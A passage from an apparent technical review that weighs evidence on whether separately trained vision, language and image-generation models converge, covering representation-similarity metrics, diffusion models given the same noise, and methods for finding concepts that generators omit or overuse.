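Taken strictly, the hypothesis implies that models agree on all distances between images. Agreement on nearest neighbours is a much weaker requirement, as networks A and C show. Shi and colleagues argue that several recent studies disagree about the hypothesis mainly because they test different degrees of agreement, and they reran the main comparisons to check this.

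One of these studies, by Gröger and colleagues (2026), concludes that the convergence is limited to local neighbourhoods. According to Shi and colleagues, it corrected each score for chance by randomly re-pairing the inputs. The nearest-neighbour score still grew with model size, but the growth in CKA largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues reply that larger models often have more effective dimensions, which raises CKA's chance level, and that taking the best pair of layers before the correction makes this worse. Shi and colleagues compared 17 vision models with four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model.

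| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layers fixed in advance, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. This weakens the case against global convergence but does not establish convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results come from only three model sizes each. Correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best one did not restore the LLaMA-1 trend, although Shi and colleagues had predicted it would. A different way of preparing the activations reversed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours, so it is hard to put much weight on those trends.

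Koepke and colleagues (2026) object on different grounds. They argue that models share only a coarse structure, because the nearest-neighbour score collapses on larger sets of images. Shi and colleagues reproduced the drop. With k = 10, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. But the ten closest images are much closer in a larger set, so the test is stricter. When Shi and colleagues increased k in proportion to the number of images, the score stayed nearly constant. Even with k fixed at 10, the score expected by chance fell faster than the actual score, so agreement rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance.

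The drop is only partly an artefact. The score hardly fell between copies of one language model trained from different random starts, fell somewhat between different vision models, and fell most between vision and language models. Models that learned in different ways do seem to disagree more about fine distinctions, which matter for many failures of image generators.

You et al. (2026) used minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the images, to argue that models share global structure. Shi et al. found that about 88% of the links shared by two models join an image to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the trees adds little to the nearest-neighbour score.

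They also tested whether networks that learn from the same data by different methods end up with similar representations. In a simplified mathematical model, two kinds of contrastive learner agreed on the order of all distances in 94 of 96 pairs, but only with about 17 billion training examples. In ordinary networks trained on 500,000 small images, all 64 pairs failed the test for agreement even on nearest neighbours. GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models differ in their objectives at least as much as two contrastive methods do, so this result is a reason not to assume that their representations converge.

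### Allowing for a linear map

Networks with identical outputs can represent images differently. A linear autoencoder, for example, compresses an image x with a matrix E and rebuilds it with a matrix W, so its output is WEx. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves every output unchanged but can stretch the compressed codes, changing the distances between them. When Shi and colleagues trained pairs of such autoencoders by plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs agreed closely on CKA or on nearest neighbours at any finite number of examples they used. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made agreement reliable from about 4,000 examples.

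A low CKA can therefore hide the fact that two networks contain the same information. To check for this, researchers can look for the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖ Maᵢ − bᵢ ‖²

and test it on images that they did not use to fit it. This is a generous test, since M can stretch some directions and shrink others. A stricter version allows M only to rotate the activations, which preserves all distances. Researchers can also join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted linear layer and see whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi that did this successfully with networks trained on different photographs, one set for recognising objects and one for recognising places.

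Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared rotations with unrestricted linear maps in a large set of models. They did not use ordinary activations. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

v = Jᵀu

Here u is the vector with which the model scores the word at its output, and J is the average derivative of the final layer's activations with respect to the chosen layer's. Among 23 language models from five families, the CKA between these directions rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. It was 0.64 for the output vectors alone and 0.002 after shuffling the words. A rotation between two models, fitted on 6,000 words, was then used to transfer the directions for 300 others. The transferred directions reproduced the effects of the receiving model's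 own directions 92% as well as directions transferred by an unrestricted linear map, so most of what a linear map can transfer between these models can be transferred by rotation alone, without stretching.

The results for images are more limited. Murphy and Brostow rotated directions from language models into the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL to replace one object with another. The new object appeared in 55% of the images, compared with 66% using an unrestricted linear map instead of a rotation and 89% using the generator's own directions. Like the safety directions transferred by Poppi and colleagues, these changes act on the prompt and do not alter the network that draws the image.

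Murphy and Brostow also tested image classifiers trained without text. Directions from language models raised the odds of the intended category about 20-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own directions, and about two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did not align with language models in this way. Their nearest-neighbour score was 0.140, below the 0.174 for versions with randomised layers. Murphy and Brostow conclude that such alignment seems to require a model trained end to end to produce words or categories. A diffusion model's denoising network produces neither, so the finding may not extend to it.

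### Diffusion transformers measured directly

Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, measured the similarity between image generators and vision encoders. They used two diffusion transformers, SiT and DiT, trained to generate images from ImageNet's categories. They passed 10,000 ImageNet images through the generators and the encoder DINOv2, then measured the similarity of their representations using CKNNA with k = 10.

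SiT was more similar to DINOv2 than a masked autoencoder was. This similarity increased with model size and longer training, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. But MoCov3, another encoder that learns from unlabelled images, was more similar to DINOv2 than SiT was even after 7 million training steps. DiT was also only weakly similar to DINOv2.

Differences between SiT's layers may explain the gap. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations, and these worked best at layer 20 of 28 and quickly got worse after that. They suggest that the later layers have to give up some information about what is in the image to produce its fine detail. If so, two generators could be fairly similar in their middle layers and still draw a hand or a letter differently. The study does not compare the generators with each other, so it does not test this.

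SiT and DiT also have nearly the same architecture, were both trained on ImageNet, and work on images compressed by the same autoencoder from the Stable Diffusion line. DINOv2's training data included ImageNet as well. Shi and colleagues add that the measurement used only one neighbourhood size and that the trend might differ at others. Overall, the results are decent evidence that diffusion transformers become somewhat more like vision encoders as they improve, but they do not show that generators from different families converge.

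### Similarity by design

For newer generators, the same measurement would be much weaker evidence, because developers have started to build the similarity in. One way is REPA, which Yu and colleagues introduced in the same study. It adds a second term to the generator's training objective:

total loss = denoising loss − λ × average similarity(y, h)

For each patch of the image, y is DINOv2's features for the clean version, h is a learned projection of the generator's activations for the noisy version, and λ sets the weight of the second term. In the largest models, Yu and colleagues applied the second term at layer 8. With this term, SiT reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 steps, whereas ordinary training took 7 million steps to reach 8.3.

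The method also works with other encoders. When Yu and colleagues used MoCov3 or a masked autoencoder as the target, the generator became more similar to that encoder instead. High similarity between a REPA-trained generator and DINOv2 therefore mostly reflects which encoder the generator's developers chose.

A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that the method helps so much because a generator needs features like these anyway. Some evidence supports this. After 400,000 steps, a medium-sized SiT had an FID of 18.8 without a target, 12.5 with a masked autoencoder and 10.0 with DINOv2, so better encoders also made better targets. But past some point, features that were more useful for recognising images made the generator worse at producing them. Moving the target from layer 8 to layer 16 raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on the generator's features from 68.1% to 71.1%,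 but worsened the FID from 10.0 to 12.1.

*Representation Entanglement for Generation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends REPA by training the generator to produce, from noise, both an image and DINOv2's summary of that image. This gave higher CKNNA scores than REPA and reduced the FID after 4 million steps from 5.9 to 1.8. Because the generator is trained to model DINOv2's features, its similarity to DINOv2 can hardly have developed independently.

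A representation autoencoder replaces the usual image autoencoder with a frozen encoder, such as DINOv2, and a decoder trained to turn the encoder's features back into pixels. The generator learns from the start to produce those features. Diffusion models used this design first, and *RAE-AR* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to autoregressive models. A diffusion model and an autoregressive model built on the same frozen encoder would share a representation, so a match between them could not show that the two designs converge on their own.

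Generators that share an autoencoder would probably also share some failures. Images that a decoder rebuilt from DINOv2's features had a PSNR of 19.2 decibels, compared with 26.2 for an ordinary VAE, or about five times the squared error.

Yet the shared features did not remove the difficulties of autoregressive generation. Simply switching from a VAE's features to DINOv2's worsened the autoregressive model's FID from 3.2 to 15.1. Exposure bias partly explains this. During training, the model predicts each token from correct earlier tokens, but during generation it has only its own, so small errors build up. The much longer lists of numbers in DINOv2's features made this worse. Yu, Xu and colleagues closed most of the gap by putting all tokens on a common scale and adding noise to them during training, which taught the model to handle imperfect input.

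## Separately trained diffusion models given the same noise

To compare two diffusion models more directly than by matching activations, researchers can give them the same noise and see whether they produce the same image. Separately trained models often do. This is surprising because training mixes each photograph with new random noise every time, so no photograph is paired with a particular noise pattern.

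### Deterministic sampling

A diffusion model can generate images with a stochastic sampler, which removes some noise at each step and then adds a little fresh noise, or with a deterministic one, which adds none. Deterministic sampling is easiest to describe if the noisy image is x = image + s × noise, with s falling from a large value to zero. (This is the earlier mixture, a × image + b × noise, divided by a, so s = b/a.) The sampler follows the equation

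dx/ds = −s × score(x, s)

As s falls, x moves in the direction of the score function, which comes from the denoiser D, the network's estimate of the clean image:

score(x, s) = (D(x, s) − x) / s²

In the simplest version, a step from noise level s to a lower level s′ replaces x with

x′ = D + (s′/s)(x − D)

so it keeps a fraction s′/s of the gap between the noisy image and the estimate of the clean one. The only random input is the starting noise. Given enough steps, the finished image depends only on that noise and the learned score function. Two models with the same score function will therefore turn the same noise into the same image, even if one is a U-Net and the other a transformer.

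### An example with two training points

Suppose the training data consist of just two numbers, −1 and +1, in equal amounts. A noisy value x could have come from either, with relative probabilities e^(−(x+1)²/2s²) and e^(−(x−1)²/2s²). The denoiser with the smallest average squared error returns the average of −1 and +1, weighted by these probabilities:

D(x, s) = (e^(x/s²) − e^(−x/s²)) / (e^(x/s²) + e^(−x/s²)) = tanh(x/s²)

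The table follows a starting value of 1 from s = 2 down to zero in three steps.

| Noise level s | Value x | Estimate tanh(x/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.98 | |

With more steps, the result gets closer to 1. Since tanh(x/s²) always has the same sign as x, the value never crosses zero, so positive noise ends at +1 and negative noise at −1. Every model that learns the best denoiser maps noise to these values in the same way, because only one function minimises the squared error.

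GANs have no such constraint. A GAN that turned positive noise into −1 and negative noise into +1 would produce each number as often as one that did the reverse, so training would favor neither assignment. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that rotating bell-shaped noise leaves its distribution unchanged. GANs and VAEs can therefore assign images to noise in many equally good ways, and separate training runs can end up with different ones.

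For a training set of N images, the best denoiser is again a weighted average of those images. Image yᵢ gets a weight proportional to e^(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2s²), where ‖x − yᵢ‖ is the distance from yᵢ to the noisy image x. But a model that reached this optimum would only reproduce its training images, just as the model in the example only produces −1 and +1. A useful generator has to fall short of this optimum, so the argument does not explain why useful generators would agree.

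### The reproducibility score

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, a study first released in 2023, measured how often diffusion models agree. They gave two models the same 10,000 noise inputs and compared each pair of images with SSCD, a network built to detect copied pictures. Their reproducibility score is

probability that SSCD similarity > 0.6

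where the similarity is the cosine between the network's features for the two images. A score of 0.7 means that 70% of the noise inputs led to near-copies.

The main comparison covered seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The models differed in architecture, training method, sampler and the way training added noise, and two generated an image in a single step. All the samplers were deterministic. Even the least similar pair of models had a reproducibility score of about 0.7. A second measure was the share of image pairs whose pixels differed by less than 15 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. The lowest score on this measure for any two models was 0.68. In a larger comparison of 20 models, every pair had a reproducibility score above 0.6, and models with similar architectures tended to score higher.

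This is strong evidence that models trained on the same photographs learn much the same map from noise to images. The evidence that this holds across architectures is weaker, because six of the seven models used related U-Nets and the seventh, U-ViT, was a transformer. The larger comparison added one more transformer, DiT.

The score is also a fairly crude test of shared failures. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, too small to show fingers or lettering clearly. A copy detector also has to recognise a picture after small edits, so it could well count two hands as copies even if one had an extra finger. Two models with a high score probably share gross errors, such as a missing object, but could still differ in the details. Two models with a score of 0.7 also produce clearly different images for 30% of noise inputs.

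Zhang and colleagues found little agreement between two GANs trained on CIFAR-10, or between two VAEs trained on handwritten digits. They take this to mean that GANs and VAEs fail to capture the underlying distribution of images. But the two GANs in the example above would both capture it perfectly while disagreeing on every input, so low agreement isn't evidence about what a GAN has learned.

### Memorizing and generalizing

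Models can agree because they memorized the same training images. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a generated image was new, meaning its SSCD similarity to every training image was at most 0.6. They trained U-Nets of several sizes on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10.

With few training images, the models agreed closely but produced almost nothing new. Their images also matched those from the best-denoiser formula, so the networks had come close to memorizing the data. With more training images, agreement fell, then rose again once the training set was too large to memorize. By then the models were producing new images.

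Zhang and colleagues conclude that models in this second regime learn the true distribution of images. To test this on a known distribution, they generated 50,000 images with one trained model and trained a second model of the same architecture on only those images. The two models had a reproducibility score of 0.80, although the second model's training data did not include the noise that produced the images. A set of images therefore seems enough to recover most of the noise-to-image map, at least when the architecture stays the same.

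All seven main models still learned from the same photographs. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, removed this overlap. They filtered near-duplicates out of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, divided the remaining images into two sets with none in common, and trained a U-Net on each. With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, it produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces no longer resembled the closest training images. Photographs of bedrooms gave a similar result.

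Even then, the two networks produced different faces for some noise inputs. Their paths were the same at first and separated about halfway through.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues interpret agreement between networks more cautiously than Zhang and colleagues do. Agreement shows that the result no longer depends on which photographs a network was trained on, but two networks can agree on a wrong answer. For example, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a U-Net on 100,000 simple images of disks that differed only in the disk's position and size and in the brightness of the disk and background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only the five kinds of change that these properties allow. The U-Net also kept wavy patterns along the disk's edge and across the background, so it removed less noise than the best denoiser would. A second architecture made a similar error on other simple images.

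The architecture therefore seems to bias the network toward certain patterns whether or not the data contain them. In another test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every face in the same random way. An ideal denoiser would do equally well on the scrambled faces, since it could unscramble them first, but the trained network did much worse. Such biases help a network learn from relatively few photographs, but they could also cause separately trained networks to make the same errors.

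### What counts as the same noise

A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so "the same noise" has to include that noise too. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) trained 100 diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and fixed the whole sequence of noise. Images from different models were then often impossible to tell apart by eye, and their pixels were far closer than with different noise sequences. Georgiev and colleagues call this seed consistency and rely on it to study the effect of training images. They remove the images that seem to matter most for a generated picture, retrain the model and generate again from the same seed.

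Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used a stochastic sampler for the faces. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) retested those networks, varying the starting noise and the added noise separately. They measured agreement by the cosine similarity of the images, where 1 means identical except possibly in brightness.

| Starting noise | Noise added during sampling | Average similarity |
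|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.93 |
| Different | Same | 0.89 |
| Same or different | Different | 0.02 |

The starting noise hardly mattered, probably because the sampler gradually replaces it with new noise. In the version Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe, each step removes about 1% of the existing noise and adds enough new noise that the total falls by only 0.1%. After roughly 700 steps, the noise level has halved, and the starting noise is down to about a thousandth of its original strength.

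Emmerling and colleagues then replaced one fifth of the added noise at a time. Replacing the first or last fifth had less effect on the finished face than replacing one in between. Early on, the networks move toward a similar average face whatever the noise, and near the end they mostly refine a face that is already there.

This makes the CelebA result somewhat less striking, because the two networks receive the same guidance hundreds of times. Emmerling and colleagues also got similar images from two U-Nets trained on non-overlapping sets of only 500 butterfly photographs each. The face networks converged only with far more photographs, though butterfly photographs may look more alike than faces do.

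However, shared noise during sampling cannot explain the whole effect, which also appears with deterministic samplers that add no noise after the starting point. Zhang and colleagues used only deterministic samplers. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also ran a deterministic test with two smaller networks trained on separate sets of 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, and the networks again produced nearly identical images.

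### How much simple statistics explain

Wang and colleagues offer the clearest explanation so far for why models with separate training images agree. They start with a denoiser that can only multiply and add, with no other operations. Training such a denoiser uses just two facts about the data: the average image, and the covariance, which describes how pixels vary together. The covariance can be broken down into a set of patterns, each with its own variance λ. For a face, patterns with a large λ might be overall brightness or light from one side, while those with a small λ are fine details. Along each pattern, the denoiser keeps a fraction

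λ / (λ + s²)

of the noisy image's difference from the average. Deterministic sampling from noise level S then multiplies the starting noise along that pattern by

√( λ / (λ + S²) )

In the example with −1 and +1, the average is 0 and λ is 1. With the linear denoiser, a starting value of 1 at S = 2 ends at 1/√5, or about 0.45, which has the correct sign but falls short of the data point at +1.

Wang and colleagues found something similar with real images. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 images from the FFHQ collection of faces. From the same noise, all four networks produced similar faces. These resembled one another more than they resembled the nearest training images, so memorization does not explain the similarity. The linear denoisers for the two sets produced almost the same blurry faces, because large random samples from the same collection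 have almost the same average and covariance. These blurry faces also looked similar to those from the four networks.

The explanation is incomplete. Faces closer to the linear prediction did agree more between halves, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The linear denoiser also captures little of the concepts that matter most for failures. It can describe where an image tends to be light or dark, but it cannot represent a rule such as five fingers to a hand.

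The theory does predict where models should differ. For two linear denoisers trained on separate samples, the expected disagreement along a pattern is proportional to

λ / (λ + κ)²

where κ is the squared noise level, adjusted upwards because the data are limited. This is largest when λ equals κ. At high noise, the denoisers therefore disagree most about broad shapes, and at low noise about fine detail. Limited data also make them treat faint patterns as noise and pull them towards the average image, so details take more examples to learn. Wang and colleagues found the same tendencies in their U-Nets and transformers. Two generators with different training images may thus share a layout and still draw its details differently.

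Agreement also depends on the training sets being alike. When Wang and colleagues divided the images so that the halves had a different average or variance, the models produced markedly less similar images from the same noise. Random halves of one collection are about as similar as two training sets can be, so the experiments with separate photographs are weak evidence that models from different companies, which collect and filter their own data, would agree.

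Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have different categories, and found striking resemblances between images generated from the same noise. When they gave one model the same noise but asked for different categories, the objects changed, while features such as colour often stayed the same. The similarity across datasets fits the linear theory, since the two datasets probably have similar averages and covariances. The models seem to share a colour scheme and a rough layout more than a set of concepts.

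### Inpainting separates U-Nets from transformers

Inpainting means filling in a hidden part of an image. Zhang and colleagues tested it with five U-Nets and two transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They hid a central square covering 25% of each image in an easy version and 61% in a hard one. Agreement stayed high among the U-Nets and between the two transformers, but dropped between a U-Net and a transformer. The size of the drop depended on the image. Scores between the two architectures stayed above 0.5 for one partly hidden image and fell below 0.3 for another. Agreement was also lower when the hidden square was larger.

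The method adds a correction to each sampling step. After the ordinary step has produced x′, the sampler computes

x″ = x′ − gradient of ‖z − A(D(x))‖²

Here z contains the visible pixels, and A removes the hidden area from the estimated clean image D(x). The gradient is the direction of change in x that would most increase the mismatch with the visible pixels, so subtracting it reduces the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues removed all randomness from the procedure except the starting noise.

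They suggest two possible reasons for the drop. One is that the correction depends on how D changes with its input, as well as on the value of D. Two functions can have almost the same values but very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. U-Nets and transformers might therefore agree on the clean image but disagree on the correction. The other possibility is that the correction pushes x into regions not covered in training, where nothing forces the networks to agree.

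Zhang and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Either would mean that the networks learned different functions that agree on ordinary inputs. The networks' outputs on unusual inputs, and their failures, could then differ in ways that depend on the architecture.

Matching images are also weak evidence of matching representations, as Shi and colleagues showed with linear autoencoders. A U-Net and a transformer could turn the same noise into the same image of a cat without encoding "cat" in a similar way, and none of the experiments with shared noise compared activations to check.

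### Larger models

The evidence is weaker for models closer to commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues report agreement among five models trained on ImageNet and given the same noise and category. Because ImageNet is more complex, they lowered the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. This choice is defensible, since earlier work had found that pairs of images scoring above 0.4 look very similar. But more pairs count as matches under the lower threshold, and the scores are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

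For text prompts, they compared four early versions of Stable Diffusion, v1-1 to v1-4, again with a threshold of 0.4. They used 1,000 noise inputs and one prompt, for a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse. The reproducibility score between v1-3 and v1-4 was 0.63, while all pairs among v1-1, v1-2 and v1-3 scored below 0.21. With the same prompt but different noise, the scores were close to zero, so the prompt alone did not produce the matches.

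These models were not independent. Version v1-2 continued the training of v1-1, and both v1-3 and v1-4 continued from v1-2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high score of v1-3 and v1-4 to their shared training images, since the earlier versions used different parts of LAION-5B. That is plausible, but the two versions also started from the same weights. The low scores are more informative, because further training was enough to make most of v1-3's images differ from those of v1-2, even though v1-3 began as a copy of v1-2.

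Some pairs from v1-3 and v1-4 were mirror images of each other. Zhang and colleagues suspect the developers randomly flipped photographs during training, which would make both orientations about equally likely. If so, 0.63 may understate how often the two versions generated the same scene.

Georgiev and colleagues also compared several versions of Stable Diffusion, including v1-5, and found that images from the same noise looked much more alike than images from different noise. This is a weaker similarity than near-copying, and it is consistent with the low scores, because the noise can influence the composition without determining the whole picture.

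None of these experiments used text-to-image models from different developers. Such a test would be hard to set up because most of these models start from noise in the compressed space of an image autoencoder, and the same numbers represent different things in different autoencoders. Comparing a diffusion model with a GAN or an autoregressive model would be harder still, because neither has a starting noise that researchers could match with the diffusion model's. A GAN's random input has no fixed relation to the pixels, and an autoregressive model uses randomness to choose one token after another.

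## Which concepts generated images lack or overuse

Comparing finished images avoids this problem, because every generator produces them. Researchers can count how often a concept appears in a large set of generated images and compare that with its frequency in real photographs or another generator's images. This doesn't require access to a model's activations or starting noise. However, researchers usually rely on another network to do the counting, and that network makes errors of its own.

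### Missing objects in GAN images

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared the objects in real bedroom photographs with those in bedrooms generated by three GANs, all trained on the same collection of photographs. They ran 10,000 images from each GAN and 10,000 real photographs through a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes, and compared the average number of pixels each class covered.

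To summarise the differences, they defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

FSD = ‖μg − μt‖² + Tr( Σg + Σt − 2(ΣgΣt)^½ )

Here μg and μt are the average pixel counts per class in the generated and training images, Σg and Σt are the covariances of those counts, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

| GAN | FSD | Objects it generated too little of |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
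| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several kinds of furniture |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |

Two random samples of real bedrooms differed only slightly, so sampling noise doesn't explain the larger gaps. The training data doesn't explain them either, because it was the same for all three models. But some omissions recurred. Progressive GAN and StyleGAN both produced too few people, and a Progressive GAN trained on churches also left out people, as well as cars and fences.

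The list of objects is more useful than the FSD, which doesn't show whether a GAN draws too much or too little of an object. For a single class, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If curtains cover 10% of a real bedroom on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and 6% of a generated one, with a standard deviation of 5, the FSD is 4² + 3² = 25. It would also be 25 if the generated curtains covered 14% on average, with the same standard deviation of 5. Large objects also dominate the FSD. Counting only the changes in averages, shrinking beds from 20% to 18% of the picture would add 4, while losing all the lamps, which normally cover 0.5%, would add only 0.25.

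A low pixel count could mean that a GAN leaves an object out or draws it too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest images the GAN could produce. Searching over the GAN's original input worked badly, so they searched over the input to its later layers instead. These layers can produce every image that the whole GAN can, and more, so if they cannot produce an object, the whole GAN cannot either.

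Large human figures and fences were missing from the reconstructions. The GAN had filled in the scene as if they had never been there, rather than drawing them badly. The search that produced these reconstructions also reproduced the GAN's own images almost perfectly, which is good evidence that it works. But it started from an estimate by a network trained only on the GAN's own activations, which seldom involve people, and it penalised large departures from that estimate. The omissions may therefore look somewhat more complete than they are.

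Diffusion models seem to fail differently on hands, usually drawing them with the wrong fingers instead of leaving them out. One plausible reason is that a GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's feedback on the generator's own images, so if it never draws people, it gets no direct correction about them. But a diffusion model is trained to denoise every training photograph, including the ones with people. Bau and colleagues tested no diffusion models, so this is only a hypothesis.

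### Types of image that one generator makes more often

Unlike segmentation, differential clustering does not require a list of object classes in advance. *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models* (Zhang, Li and Farnia, 2024) defines the task as finding the types of image that are more common in a generator's output than in a reference set, which can be another generator's output or real images.

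Their method, KEN (kernel-based entropic novelty), relies on a kernel, which is a function k(x, y) that is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. Using a kernel amounts to giving each image x a vector φ(x) such that

φ(x) · φ(y) = k(x, y)

The average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over all of a generator's images is a matrix C. If the images fall into clearly separate types, each type has a direction of its own, at right angles to the others. That direction is an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue is the share of images that belong to the type. Subtracting one generator's matrix from another's therefore subtracts the shares:

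| Type of image | Generator A | Generator B | Eigenvalue of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 30% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Cars | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Beaches | 40% | 60% | −0.2 |

The method does not require the labels in the left-hand column. It finds the directions with large positive eigenvalues, and a researcher looks at the images furthest along each direction to identify the type.

Comparing every pair of images soon takes a lot of computation. For 50,000 images from each of two generators, the kernel matrix has 10 billion values. *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation with a method called FINC. It replaces φ with a fixed number of sines and cosines at random frequencies, whose products approximate the kernel. The size of the matrices then no longer depends on the number of images.

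Text-to-image models may differ in their output only for certain prompts. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia) therefore compares prompt-image pairs. Its kernel multiplies the similarity of two prompts by the similarity of their images, so it is high only when both are alike. The leading directions then identify groups of prompts on which the models disagree. The method does not need several images for each prompt.

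All of this helps find differences between generators, but a difference isn't necessarily a failure. If generator A draws more dogs than generator B, either could be closer to reality, or neither. Anything both generators lack cancels out in the subtraction, so comparing them directly cannot reveal shared failures. A concept such as a blurred background can also occur in portraits, product shots and street scenes, so it may never form a type of its own.

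### Measuring 32,000 concepts

Bohacek and colleagues count individual concepts instead of types of image, and compare each generator with real images. They took 10,000 image-caption pairs from a filtered re-release of LAION-5B. Four text-to-image diffusion models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) each generated one image per caption.

DINOv2 then turned every real and generated image into features at 261 positions. An SAE represented the features at each position using at most five concepts from a dictionary of 32,000. Bohacek and colleagues had trained the SAE on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. They used a variant in which each dictionary direction must be a weighted average of real features, because an ordinary SAE's dictionary can change considerably depending on its random initialization.

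For each concept, they measured

δ = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the concept's average activation in the generated images minus its average activation in the real ones. T is a constant, which they set to 0.8. A δ of 0.5 means that the two averages are equal. They call a concept a suppressed blindspot if δ is below 0.1 and an exaggerated one if δ is above 0.9.

The published definition is inconsistent about the sign of d. It treats activation as an energy, and in one line a higher energy makes a concept less probable, which would reverse the meaning of δ. The reported results fit the convention above, where more activation means more of the concept and a low δ means that generated images contain too little of it.

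Suppose a concept has an average activation of 2.5 in real images and 0.5 in generated ones. Then d = −2 and δ = 1 / (1 + e^2.5) = 0.08, so the concept counts as suppressed. With T = 1, δ would be 0.12 and the concept would not count. The number of blindspots therefore depends on a fairly arbitrary constant, although the ranking of concepts does not. The cut-offs also don't translate simply into frequencies. A δ of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 if activations behave exactly like energies, but it doesn't mean that the concept appears a ninth as often as it should.

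The formula for δ is hard to reconcile with the reported blindspots when concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 1% of real images with an activation of 10, and never in generated images, its average activation in real images is 0.1, so d = −0.1 and δ = 0.47. That score is almost neutral, even though the generator has lost the concept entirely. Yet the reported blindspots include bird feeders, which surely appear in few of the 10,000 web images. The published scores probably involve some rescaling that the formula leaves out, so it is safer to trust the order of the concepts than the exact values.

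Sampling error is a smaller concern for any single score. Bohacek and colleagues derive a bound on it, although their proof omits a factor of two. With the factor restored and activations between 0 and 10, the chance that a concept's δ is off by more than 0.1 is below 1 in 10,000. They acknowledge that 10,000 images may still be too few to cover the rarest concepts.

### What the four models lack and overuse

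All four models strongly suppressed some concepts and strongly exaggerated others, but suppression was more common. The distribution of δ had a longer tail on the low side for every model, with a skewness of −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky.

| Concept | Kind of blindspot | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Solid white areas on documents | Suppressed | All four models |
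| Pan | Suppressed | Kandinsky only |
| Bird feeder | Suppressed | Kandinsky, but not Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Glossy DVD disc | Suppressed | Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not Kandinsky |
| Shadow under an animal | Exaggerated | All four models |

Wooden backgrounds and palm trees were also among the exaggerated concepts. Related concepts tended to have similar scores, so blindspots came in groups.

Part of the tendency towards suppression could come from a sampling setting called guidance. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and combines them as

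prediction = without caption + w × (with caption − without caption)

A w above 1 pushes the image further towards what the caption mentions, usually at the expense of incidental details. Bohacek and colleagues used w = 7.5 for three of the models and w = 4 for Kandinsky, which had the least skewed distribution. That fits the explanation, but only one of the four models had a lower w, and the same w can have different effects in different models. Running one model at several values of w would be a straightforward test.

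The bird feeder and the DVD disc provide the best evidence that the models fail on different concepts. Bohacek and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o for 50 prompts about each concept, generated five images per prompt and reviewed all the images by hand. Kandinsky generally failed to produce a bird feeder, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could. The reverse was true for DVD discs. A difference in overall quality can't explain this, because each model succeeded where the other failed. The finding also doesn't depend on δ or its cut-offs, because people judged the images.

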